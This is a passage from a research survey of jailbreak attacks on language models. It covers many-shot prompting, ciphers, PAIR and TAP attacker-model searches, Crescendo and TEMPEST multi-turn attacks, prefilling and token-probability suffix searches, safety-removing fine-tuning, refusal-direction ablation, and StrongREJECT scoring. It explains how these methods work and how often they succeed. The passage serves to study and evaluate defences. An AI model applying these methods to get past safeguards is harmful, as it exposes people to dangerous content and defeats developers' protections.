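Each fourfold increase in the number of examples halves the value in the middle column. Someone who tested a few requests with four examples each would probably see no harmful answers and might conclude that the attack fails, although the probability has already risen more than fiftyfold. The law describes the probability of one particular answer, so these percentages are not attack success rates.

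The team then compared models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family. On many tasks, larger models had a larger *α*, so they needed fewer examples. If *α* were 0.6 in the example above, 32 examples would have the same effect as 64. Size made the models more vulnerable to this attack, at least within one family and with similar training.

Fine-tuning mostly changed *C*. Both supervised learning and reinforcement learning made a harmful answer less likely at the start, but additional examples still raised its probability at about the same rate. If training doubled *C* to 16, an attacker would need 256 examples to reach the 37% that previously took 64. This could be enough to protect a model with a short context window, but the team found that adding a competing-objectives jailbreak reduced the number of examples needed.

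Training directly against the attack had the same limitation. When the researchers taught models to respond harmlessly to many-shot prompts, *C* again rose while *α* barely changed. They trained on prompts with up to ten examples and tested the supervised version with up to 30, so the experiment doesn't rule out that training on much longer prompts would work better.

The same kind of power law appeared on harmless tasks such as trivia and logic questions. Anil and colleagues took this as evidence that the attack relies on ordinary in-context learning, which developers would not want to remove. This explanation fits the fine-tuning results well, but two effects can follow the same kind of power law and still have different causes.

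Changing the prompt before it reached the model was a better defense than fine-tuning. With 205 examples, the attack succeeded 61% of the time on requests involving deception. Adding examples of refusals cut the success rate only to 54%, but placing a warning before and after the prompt cut it to 2%. The team did not measure how the warning affected ordinary use.

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the power law again in the 8B version of Llama 3.1, a small open model with a much longer context window than Llama 2. Small models are therefore useful for studying how the attack works, as long as their context windows can fit enough examples. The closest evidence on frontier systems again comes from Timm and colleagues, whose 67 techniques included invented conversation history. An invented history can be short, so their results don't show how Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would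 respond to hundreds of examples.

### Patched codes and new abilities

Developers have mostly patched the simplest forms of encoded request. Base64 stopped working on GPT-4 within months, and plain translation rarely worked on the models of 2024 and 2025. But ciphers as a general method kept working, at least on models without reasoning and on some reasoning models. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to scramble the alphabet, as Rivasseau points out, so a developer can't train on each one. A lasting fix would have to make the model judge the decoded request or treat any use of a secret code as suspicious.

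The claim that random ciphers could not work stopped being true within about a year, because it described what models could do in 2023. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, like Wei and colleagues, also gave a broader explanation that has held up: a model that learns to read a new code doesn't automatically refuse harmful requests written in it.

Many-shot prompts worked on the frontier models of their time, and they don't depend on a fixed text that a developer could block. It is less certain that they still work on the best-defended systems. The power law has held on a later model, and it implies that longer context windows and faster in-context learning can undo protection that only raises the number of examples needed. The warning text may be an exception, because it nearly stopped the attack even with 205 examples, but Anil and colleagues did not test its effect on ordinary use.

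## Attacks written by another model or spread over a conversation

Ciphers and many-shot prompts depend heavily on the target model's abilities. Other attacks depend just as much on a second language model, which writes the prompts and revises them when they fail. In 2023 this model was usually a lightly safeguarded open one such as Vicuna, but researchers have since used much stronger ones. An attacker can also spread a request over several messages so that no single message looks harmful.

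### One model attacking another

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey et al., 2023) introduced an attack called Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). An attacker model receives a harmful request and instructions to find a wording that the target model will answer. It writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge model scores the reply. The attacker then receives the reply and the score, notes what to change, and writes a new prompt. Each attempt starts a new conversation with the target, which receives only the latest prompt.

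In the standard setting, 30 of these exchanges ran in parallel with up to three attempts each, or at most 90 prompts per request. The attacker's instructions were to use role play, logical argument or appeals to authority, so PAIR largely automated what people were already doing by hand. Most successes came on the first or second attempt of an exchange, which suggests that trying many different openings mattered more than refining any one of them.

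*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR into a branching search called Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). In each round, the attacker writes four variations of every prompt it is still working on. An evaluator model removes the variations that have drifted from the original request, and the rest go to the target. The evaluator then scores the target's replies, and the ten highest-scoring prompts go into the next round. The search stops after a success or after ten rounds.

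Mehrotra and colleagues ran both methods on 50 AdvBench requests, using Vicuna-13B as the attacker and GPT-4 as the evaluator. They added the two newest targets, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, in 2024.

| Target model | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna (13B) | 94% | 98% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56% | 76% |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 90% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 94% |
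| PaLM-2 | 86% | 98% |
| Gemini Pro | 81% | 96% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 60% |

The smallest model in the table, Llama 2, was the hardest to jailbreak. A researcher who tested these attacks only on Llama 2 would have dismissed them, although they worked on nearly every leading commercial model of the time. Chao and colleagues found the same pattern with a stronger attacker (Mixtral), different requests and a stricter judge. PAIR succeeded on 48% of requests against GPT-4 and 73% against Gemini Pro, but only 4% against Llama 2 and none against Claude 2.

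Without branching, TAP's success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%, even though Mehrotra and colleagues repeated the search 40 times to make up for the smaller number of prompts. Without the step that removes off-topic prompts, the rate fell only to 72%, but the attack needed more than twice as many messages to the target.

TAP's search worked much better on GPT-4 than the prompts it had already found for Vicuna. Of 49 prompts that had jailbroken Vicuna, only seven also worked on GPT-4 and four on Claude 3 Opus. But when the search ran directly on GPT-4, it found a working prompt for 90% of the requests. Anyone who tested GPT-4 with only the Vicuna prompts would have greatly underestimated TAP.

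### Requests spread over several messages

PAIR and TAP look for one message that works by itself. In *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) of Microsoft described Crescendo, an attack that uses a whole conversation. The attacker starts with a harmless question about the general subject and then asks for slightly more each time, referring back to the model's replies. When the model refuses, the attacker takes back the last message and rewords it.

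None of the user's messages contains an openly harmful request, so a filter that checks only those messages has little to detect. Russinovich and colleagues think the attack works because language models tend to continue patterns and give particular weight to recent text, especially text they generated. They compare it to the "foot-in-the-door" technique, in which a person who has agreed to a small favour is more likely to agree to a bigger one.

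The researchers first tested Crescendo by hand on seven models, including GPT-4, Gemini Ultra, Claude 3 and the 70B version of Llama 3. With up to four attempts per task, they succeeded in 69 of 70 combinations of model and task. The ten tasks varied a lot in seriousness, from producing instructions for making drugs or weapons to writing a rant full of swearing or a story in which one character stabs another.

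Russinovich and colleagues then automated the attack, using a language model as the attacker. They report that on a set of AdvBench requests, it outperformed PAIR, many-shot prompts and two other conversational attacks by 29–61% on GPT-4 and 49–71% on Gemini Pro.

A defense that stops single-message attacks may not stop attacks spread over a conversation. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, on a Llama model with circuit breakers, a form of training that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. Earlier research had found that circuit breakers cut the success rate of unfamiliar single-message attacks to 3.8% on average, but Crescendo still succeeded. The automated scores sometimes differed from the researchers' own judgments of what counted as a jailbreak,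 so they also carried out five of the attacks by hand to confirm the result.

### TEMPEST on the open models of 2025

TEMPEST, a 2025 attack by Zhou and Arel, combines the two ideas by running a tree search over conversations. It runs several conversations at once, drops those that aren't making progress, and switches between seven strategies depending on how the target resists. Zhou and Arel reported success rates of 97% on GPT-4 and the 70B version of Llama 3.1, and 100% on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

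In December 2025, *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* repeated the attack on ten newer models, with 100 harmful requests per model. DeepSeek V3.1 replaced GPT-4 as the attacker. The attack could use up to six parallel conversations per request, with up to five messages in each.

| Target model | Success rate | Average turns | Total model calls for 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 1.0 | 893 |
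| Gemma 3 (12B) | 100% | 1.1 | 1,392 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99% | 1.6 | 2,619 |
| GLM-4.6 | 99% | 2.0 | 7,624 |
| Kimi K2 | 97% | 1.6 | 4,170 |
| Cogito 2.1 | 96% | 3.6 | 10,325 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78% | 9.8 | 24,456 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73% | 11.4 | 24,301 |
| MiniMax M2 | 55% | 22.7 | 13,063 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% | 17.2 | 8,658 |

Six of the ten models were about as easy to jailbreak as GPT-4 had been. The other four were clearly harder, and three of them were also the most expensive to attack. The total cost, including calls to the attacker and the judge, was 27 times higher for GPT-OSS-20B than for Mistral Large 3.

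Extra turns made little difference against the weakest models. Mistral Large 3 usually complied with the first message, so its 100% result mainly shows that DeepSeek V3.1 could write a good opening. Some of the most effective openings presented the request as ethics research or safety-filter calibration, both variations on the older role-play and persuasion prompts.

The success rates may be slightly too high, because DeepSeek V3.1 was both the attacker and the main judge. A separate safety classifier agreed with it on 79% of a sample of 500 conversations. Where they disagreed, DeepSeek was more than twice as likely as the classifier to have labeled the answer harmful.

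The ten "frontier models" in the study all have published weights. The study did not test the best closed models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so it can't show whether those had the same weakness.

The sharpest contrast was between the two Kimi models. The attack's success rate was 97% on the standard version and 42% on the version that reasons before it answers. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* treats this comparison as a controlled test of reasoning because the two models have the same architecture. However, Moonshot released them as separate models, so differences in training may explain part of the drop.

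### Single messages and conversations compared

In May 2026 the networking company Cisco published a comparison that did cover closed models. For *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested each of 15 models with 2,006 single-message attacks and about 470 attacks in conversations where the attacker could adapt. Cisco sells products that protect AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in finding that the models are not safe enough by themselves. The table gives success rates for seven of the 15.

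| Target model | Single messages | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Conley and Chang conclude that a model's resistance to single-message attacks poorly predicts its resistance to attacks spread over a conversation. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 looked almost equally safe on single messages, but conversational attacks worked more than twice as often on GPT-5.4 as on Claude Opus 4.5.

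The Amazon results show that the two columns are not strictly comparable. An attacker in a conversation can always send just one message, so with the same requests and the same number of tries, attacks spread over a conversation should succeed at least as often as single-message attacks. The Nova models' lower rates in conversations therefore probably come from differences between the two tests. Cisco chose its prompts partly for their high success rates, and the two tests seem to have covered different subjects. Similar differences could explain some of the increases on other models.

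The conversation studies also count each attack separately. TEMPEST counted a request as a success if any branch of its search worked, which gives higher rates. Cisco tested the models without the filters that companies add to finished products, so its figures don't describe what users of those products would encounter.

The comparison between the two Grok settings is cleaner because the tests were identical. Turning reasoning on halved the success rate of conversational attacks. Together with the Kimi results, this is fairly good evidence that reasoning helps against such attacks. It isn't a general rule, because the past-tense attack worked on o1-preview 78% of the time, and *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* cites an attack on a model's visible reasoning that cut its refusal rate from 98% to under 2%.

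Cisco compared five attack strategies on 15 models. On average, Crescendo-style conversations succeeded least often (20%) and role play most often (30%). Success varied far more between models than between strategies, with the most and least vulnerable models about 80 to 90 percentage points apart within each strategy.

### The gap between attacker and target

The attacking model's ability also makes a large difference. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and the persuasion attack of Zeng and colleagues on more than 600 attacker-target pairs, with up to 25 tries at each of 50 HarmBench requests. Safety-trained models often refuse to help with an attack, so the researchers first fine-tuned 22 open models on about 1,500 harmful examples to remove their refusals.

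They measured each model's general ability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. To compare the scores, they converted each one to log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which they call the logit. The capability gap is

*δ* = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

It is zero when the two models score the same and negative when the target is more capable. For each target, Panfilov and colleagues took the best success rate that each attacker achieved with any of the methods and fitted a straight line. The median line across targets was

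logit(success rate) = 1.73*δ* − 0.79

Suppose the target scores 50% on MMLU-Pro. The line then gives these predictions for different attackers:

| Attacker's score | Gap *δ* | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.39 | 4% |
| 35% | −0.62 | 13% |
| 50% | 0 | 31% |
| 62% | 0.49 | 51% |

In this example, the success rate rises from 4% to 51% even though the target and attack method stay the same. The last attacker is about as capable as the strongest one in the study. Conversely, an attack with a fixed attacker becomes less effective as developers release more capable targets. Panfilov and colleagues expect human testers to become less effective too once models surpass them.

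The relation, fitted only to targets from the Qwen2.5 family, also gave fairly accurate predictions for closed reasoning models from OpenAI and Google, all of which were more capable than any of the attackers.

The clear exceptions among the 29 targets were the three Llama 2 chat models and the 8B version of Llama 3, which were all much harder to jailbreak than their scores would predict. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that these models had unusually heavy safety training, since Llama 2 was known for refusing harmless requests too. Later Llama models follow the general trend. Llama 2 was one of the standard test models of 2023, so many early studies used a target that was not typical of later models.

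The results of 2023 don't fit the relation well either. Vicuna was far less capable than GPT-4 but wrote prompts that jailbroke GPT-4 for 90% of requests. GPT-4 was also the judge in that experiment, but this probably doesn't explain the result. In a separate test of PAIR, Panfilov and colleagues kept the attacker the same and changed the judge. Better judges were more successful at picking out the most effective prompt, but they didn't increase the share of requests for which at least one of the 25 prompts worked.

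A more likely explanation is that OpenAI had not yet trained GPT-4 much against such attacks. If so, the relation arises partly because more capable models tend to be newer and have had more safety training. Davies's finding that capability scores explain only about 10% of the variation in resistance also suggests this. The evidence that stronger attackers do better is more reliable, because Panfilov and colleagues could compare many attackers on the same target.

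Special training might also let a weak model jailbreak a strong one. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describes attackers with about 1 billion parameters that learned through reinforcement learning to jailbreak much larger models. An MMLU-Pro score would not measure that skill. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but note that attackers trained on one target often do badly on newer ones.

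### Reasoning models as attackers

PAIR and TAP need a program to manage the search and a judge to score the replies. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) used neither in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*. They gave four reasoning models written instructions and a harmful goal, and had each hold a ten-turn conversation with the target. The attacking models planned in reasoning that the target couldn't see. They flattered the target in about 85% of their messages, and often presented the request as educational or hypothetical.

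The headline success rate of 97.14% means that for 68 of 70 requests, at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced an answer with the highest harm score. The separate results for attackers and targets are more informative, although they also combine several pairings.

| Attacker | Requests that succeeded on any target |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% |
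| Qwen3 235B | 13% |

Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave a fully harmful answer to 90% of the requests, GPT-4o to 61% and o4-mini to 34%. Claude 4 Sonnet did so for only two of the 70. When the researchers sent the requests directly, even DeepSeek-V3 gave fully harmful answers to only 4%, so nearly all of the harmful answers resulted from the conversations with the attacker.

Qwen3 235B's failure shows that a good attacker needs more than general ability. The model often told the target what it was planning, which made the attack easy to recognise. Sometimes it confused its role with the target's and tried to prevent the jailbreak. Among the successful attackers, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually stopped once they had a harmful answer, whereas Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail.

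Hagendorff and colleagues warn of an "alignment regression", in which each new generation of reasoning models can undermine the safety training of earlier models. This fits the results of Panfilov and colleagues, but Hagendorff and colleagues' own experiment doesn't test it directly. All four attackers came out in the first half of 2025, so the study doesn't compare generations. All four were also reasoning models, so it can't show how much of their success was due to reasoning.

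### Retesting with a newer attacker

Unlike a fixed prompt such as DAN, PAIR and TAP become stronger whenever someone replaces the attacking model with a better one. Someone who runs TAP today with Vicuna as the attacker is testing whether a weak model from 2023 can jailbreak a current one. Given the capability relation, we should expect this to fail usually, so a failure would be weak evidence about TAP itself. TAP's success rate was 0% in one later test on GPT-5.1 and 4.7% on GPT-5 in the prompt-injection study by Hofer and colleagues. Before taking such low rates as evidence that a developer has fixed the problem, a reader needs to know which model wrote the attacks and how many tries it had.

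The strongest evidence that these methods can be renewed comes from *RedDarwin* (October 2026). Ma, Wu and colleagues gave an AI coding agent working versions of 47 published jailbreaks and let it rewrite and test them. The agent improved 44 of them, and the average success rate on four models rose from 18.8% to 47.3%. Ma and colleagues then tried some of the attacks on seven models from several developers, using new requests. The revised TAP succeeded 81.7% of the time on average, including 78% on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Unrevised Crescendo still averaged 42.0%, though only 20% on GPT-5.6 Luna.

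The agent had used four of those seven models while revising the attacks, but the revised TAP also succeeded 66–80% of the time on the other three. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a better attacker, because the agent also changed the procedure. It does show, as Ma and colleagues intended, that an attack can become weak in its published form while the idea behind it remains useful.

*RedDarwin* also let an agent choose freely among the old and new attacks and adapt them, sending the target at most ten messages per request. The agent jailbroke GPT-5.6 Sol on all 50 requests and Claude Sonnet 5 on 92% of them. Timm and colleagues had found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol a few months earlier, but they used fixed combinations of techniques that could not react to the target's replies. They also tested a narrower set of dangerous subjects, which OpenAI may guard more closely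 than the general harmful requests in *RedDarwin*.

Attacks written by another model and attacks spread over a conversation have therefore kept working, at least on models without the strictest filters. The prompts that PAIR and TAP found in 2023 transferred poorly to other models even then, and attackers no longer need them because they can run a new search. Good evidence supports the claim that a better attacker gets more jailbreaks. There is less support for the idea that Crescendo works because agreeing to small requests makes a model more likely to agree to larger ones, since many of TEMPEST's conversations succeeded on the first message.

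However, not every later success can be credited to the original procedures. Hagendorff and colleagues did well without a search tree or judge, so much of the credit may belong to the attacking model. The claim that TAP "still works" also can't be refuted if every failure can be blamed on a weak attacker. A fair test would use one of the strongest attackers available, give it a stated number of tries, and compare TAP with the same attacker working without the tree.

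Strong models can be difficult to use as attackers because they may refuse to write jailbreaks. When Chao and colleagues tried three attacker models in PAIR, GPT-3.5 did worst, and they suspected that its safety training was partly why. If the model is open-weight, fine-tuning can remove its refusals, as Panfilov and colleagues did. Each stronger open-weight model can therefore make these attacks more effective against systems already in use. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that developers retest their systems whenever a much stronger open-weight model comes out.

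## Attacks that need the weights or special access

TAP and Crescendo need only an ordinary conversation with the target model. Other attacks require more access, such as the ability to read the model's token probabilities, write the start of its reply, train it further or edit its internal state. A company that runs a model on its own servers can remove these options, but anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model keeps all of them.

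### Token probabilities and prefilled replies

AI companies sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests directly. APIs often have options that the chat website lacks. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, exploited two of these options.

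Since December 2023, OpenAI's API had reported the probabilities of the most likely candidates for each token of a reply. An attacker can use these probabilities to search for a suffix much as GCG does, but without the weights. The researchers wrote a fixed template that pushed the model to begin by agreeing, and added a suffix. They changed the suffix at random and kept each change that made "Sure" more likely as the first word of the reply. For difficult requests, they started from a suffix that had worked on an easier one.

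The other option was prefilling, in which the customer writes the first words of the reply and the model continues it. In a May 2024 version of *Prefill Claude's response*, Anthropic described this to developers as a "unique ability" for controlling Claude's output. Prefilling lets an attacker write the agreeing opening that GCG only makes more likely.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested 50 AdvBench requests and counted only answers to which a GPT-4 judge gave the top score.

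| Target model | Template alone | Full attack | What the full attack added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 100% | Nothing |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | 96% | Suffix search |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 100% | New template and suffix search |
| Llama 2 (7B, 13B and 70B) | 0% | 100% | Suffix search |
| Claude 2.0, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – | 100% | Prefilling |

Prefilling also reached a 100% success rate on the other three Claude models in the study. The figure for Claude 2.1 is doubtful, because the attack took up to 100 tries per request and the judge wrongly counted several answers as successes. With the other models, three alternative judges gave similar results in almost all cases.

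The researchers also tested six Claude models with a suffix they had optimised on GPT-4. It worked on 96–100% of requests to four of them, but on no requests to Claude 2.1 or Claude 3 Opus. It worked on every request to Claude 2.0, although the GCG suffixes of 2023 had barely worked on Claude 2. The later attack also used the template and repeated tries, so the comparison doesn't show that suffixes from a stronger model transfer better.

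Retesting a fixed prompt can be misleading, as the results for GPT-4o show. The standard template never worked on it, and adding a suffix search helped little, but a rewritten template succeeded 72% of the time without any search. On R2D2, a 7B model trained to resist GCG, the standard template with search failed on 88% of requests, but a template containing an example of harmful compliance succeeded on 90%. Andriushchenko and colleagues concluded that even a large set of fixed attacks can make a model look much safer than it is.

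### How companies closed the options

By the time of the study, OpenAI had already changed a related setting called logit bias, which let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. Two earlier jailbreak methods relied on the setting's effect on the reported probabilities, and both stopped working when OpenAI removed that effect.

OpenAI apparently changed its API to stop people from copying its models, not to prevent jailbreaks. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used APIs that offered this setting to copy part of the models behind them. Copying the final layer of OpenAI's small ada and babbage models cost less than $20. They told the affected companies, and report that OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response.

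Token probabilities later became unavailable on many reasoning models. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, listed them as unsupported on its reasoning models in 2025 documentation. OpenAI's 2026 guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to stop requesting them unless they have switched reasoning off. Reasoning can be switched off on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. The guide presents this as a compatibility rule, alongside similar limits on settings such as temperature, and gives no safety reason for it.

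In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users reported that several models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 still returned some token probabilities with reasoning off, though requests for more than one candidate token often caused a server error. The suffix search may therefore still be possible on some recent OpenAI models, but only when they answer without reasoning.

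Anthropic withdrew prefilling in two steps. By October 2025, its documentation listed prefilling as incompatible with extended thinking, its reasoning mode. Anthropic then announced in the *Claude Platform release notes* for February 5, 2026 that the new Claude Opus 4.6 did not support prefilling at all. Later models don't support it either, and requests that use it return an error.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers, explains that newer models follow instructions well enough to make most uses of prefilling unnecessary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 calls prefilling "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models", but does not say outright that the company removed it for this reason. Both reasons may have contributed to the removal.

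Customers can still use a weaker version of the attack by sending a false conversation history in which the model appears to have helped with harmful requests, then asking it to continue. This resembles a short many-shot prompt. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 was still vulnerable to such histories, though less so than other models.

Since August 31, 2026, Anthropic's API has also returned an error if a customer edits anything that came before a stored block of Claude's reasoning. The restriction began with new accounts on certain models. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says it is meant to prevent distillation, here meaning training a rival model on Claude's reasoning without permission. Customers can avoid the error by dropping the stored reasoning, so the rule probably does little to stop false conversation histories.

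The stated reason in two of these cases was the copying of models, and misuse was mentioned only for prefilling. An interface attack can stop working for reasons unrelated to jailbreaks, and a company could make it work again by restoring a popular feature.

Removing users' access to prefilling also doesn't necessarily change the model. Anthropic kept prefilling available to the automated auditor that tests Opus 4.6 internally, and told the model scoring those tests that harmful behaviour after a prefilled opening was not an opportunity for real-world misuse. That is reasonable for judging the product, but a good safety score therefore doesn't show that the model would resist prefilling.

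### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, usually to adapt it to a particular job. Anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune an open-weight model, and some companies sell fine-tuning as a service while keeping the weights private. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) tested both kinds of access, using Llama 2 and OpenAI's service for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents, made GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with nearly any harmful request.

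Training on common datasets with no harmful content also weakened refusals, though less. A business could therefore make a model less safe by accident while adapting it to answer customers' questions, even if the developer's original safety training was excellent.

Deliberate fine-tuning has also worked on larger and newer open models. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, also from 2023, extended the result to the largest Llama 2 model. By 2025 the method was routine enough that Panfilov and colleagues used it on 22 open models just so the models wouldn't refuse to write attacks. These studies used harmful examples, so they show that an attacker can remove refusals on purpose. They provide less evidence about how much fine-tuning on harmless data weakens a large model's refusals.

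Fine-tuning can also strengthen refusals. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did this by training GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests phrased in the past tense. A fairly small amount of training can therefore make a model refuse either more or less.

A company that offers fine-tuning as a commercial service has more control. It can inspect the customer's data, test the fine-tuned model before releasing it to the customer, and run safeguard classifiers on the model's answers. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* reports that the protections of 2023 did not cover the risks of fine-tuning by customers, so its result for GPT-3.5 Turbo is a poor guide to a service that has since added such checks. Inspecting the data cannot be a complete defence, because some of the data that weakened refusals was harmless. Testing the fine-tuned model would be more likely to catch that problem.

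### A single direction for refusal

An attacker with the weights can also remove refusals without any training. As a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, often several thousand of them, called activations. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a pattern in these numbers that controls refusal. At a given layer and position in the prompt, they took the difference between two averages:

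*r* = (average activation on harmful instructions) − (average activation on harmless instructions)

The result is a direction in the space of activations. Moving a model's activations in that direction makes them more like those that harmful instructions produce.

The team tested 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Without any intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. When the researchers removed the part of the activations along *r*, at every layer and every token, the models refused far less and gave unsafe answers. When the researchers added *r* while the models processed harmless instructions, the models refused those too. These results indicate that refusal depends on this direction and that adding it is enough to cause refusal.

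Unlike many early jailbreak findings, this one covered some of the largest open models of its time. But the method needs access to a model's activations, so outsiders cannot test whether GPT-6 or Claude has a similar direction.

Researchers still use the method on newer models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracts a refusal direction from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B by comparing prompts the models refused with prompts they answered. It then adds and removes the direction to check that it works as expected. Both are small models from existing families, so this supports the original finding but extends it only a little.

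According to a review in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues disputed the idea of a single direction in 2025, finding that whole families of directions can control refusal. This is compatible with the practical result, since an attacker still needs to find only one direction that works well. But it contradicts a literal reading of the original title, because the direction found by comparing averages would be one of many.

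The same review describes work by Zhao and colleagues, who found one direction in the model's activations associated with judging an instruction harmful and another, at a different position in the prompt, associated with refusing it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model continued to represent the request as harmful. A monitor with access to the activations might therefore detect a harmful request even after a jailbreak has succeeded.

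*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals because a request is unsafe, too vague, or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, though the safety-related directions were more similar to each other than to the rest. Adding any of the directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing too many harmless ones. But removing directions showed that refusal had several components.

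The study explains this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into simpler features. It found that all the kinds of refusal shared a core set of features, while other features affected the style of particular kinds. Arditi and colleagues had studied only refusals of harmful requests, where a single direction is a better approximation. Their explanation therefore remains a useful simplification, and later work has mostly added detail to it.

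### Hosted models and downloaded copies

On hosted models, prefilling fits the "patched" outcome, since it worked on every Claude model in the 2024 study but is no longer possible on new ones. The suffix search has fewer possible targets than before. The template, in its original form, had already failed on GPT-4o. Ordinary customers of these services could never edit activations, and they can fine-tune models only where the company offers it.

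The same methods keep working on open-weight models. Prefilling is simple on any of them, as Andriushchenko and colleagues point out, because whoever runs the model controls all the text it receives, including the start of its reply. That person can also fine-tune the model, remove a refusal direction, or switch off any filter that came with it. A developer could try to make its next open model harder to alter, but it cannot recall the copies people already have.

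The shared explanation for why prefilling and GCG work, that they make a model start its answer by agreeing, has also lasted. Anthropic's change removed only the easiest way to do this.

This difference affects which results later researchers can check. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku, one of the six Claude models in the 2024 study, on April 20, 2026, and API requests to it now return an error. Anyone with a copy of Llama 2 can still repeat the study's experiments on it and should get the same results as in 2024.

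## Whether a jailbroken model gives worse answers

An attack can get past a model's refusals and still produce an answer that is useless to the attacker. In 2024 and 2025, researchers found that this happened often, and that many jailbreaks also made models worse at ordinary questions. These findings suggested that jailbroken models were less dangerous than the published success rates implied. Tests on stronger models in 2026 give much less reason to think so.

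### Empty jailbreaks

In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) began by checking a report by Yong and colleagues that GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 43% of requests in Scots Gaelic. The published example was the start of an answer about making a bomb, cut off after the first step. Souly and colleagues sent GPT-4 the same question and read three full answers. All three began like the published example but then gave only vague advice, such as gathering materials and putting the pieces together. They tested only one question, so they couldn't tell how many of the other reported answers were similarly vague, but they found similar problems with several other jailbreaks.

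They blamed lenient judges and poor test questions, and built a replacement for both, called StrongREJECT. It has 313 requests that leading models refuse when asked plainly. Each has a checkable answer that a person with internet access could write within an hour. The judge is a language model that decides whether the answer is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, from 1 to 5. The ratings are then rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the score is

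score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here *refused* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model gives these three answers:

| Answer | Specific | Convincing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | – | – | 0 |
| Vague outline | 2 (0.25) | 3 (0.5) | 0.375 |
| Detailed, mostly credible instructions | 5 (1) | 4 (0.75) | 0.875 |

A keyword list that only looks for refusals would count two successes out of three, or 67%. The average StrongREJECT score is 0.42.

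To compare judges, the team paid five people to rate 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching scored answers 0.48 higher than the human ratings on average, and a widely used GPT-4 judge scored them 0.21 higher. StrongREJECT and the judge released with HarmBench were each only about 0.01 higher. Keyword matching also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the opposite order to the human ratings (rank correlation −0.39).

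In *How to evaluate jailbreak methods* (2024), Bowen, Emmons and colleagues, from the same team, then tested 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 70B version of Llama 3.1. Many jailbreaks with published success rates near 100% scored below 0.2. Apart from PAIR and the persuasion attack of Zeng and colleagues, no jailbreak averaged more than 0.37 on GPT-4o. The models were still far from safe, because an attacker who tried all 37 and kept the best answer to each request would have averaged 0.95.

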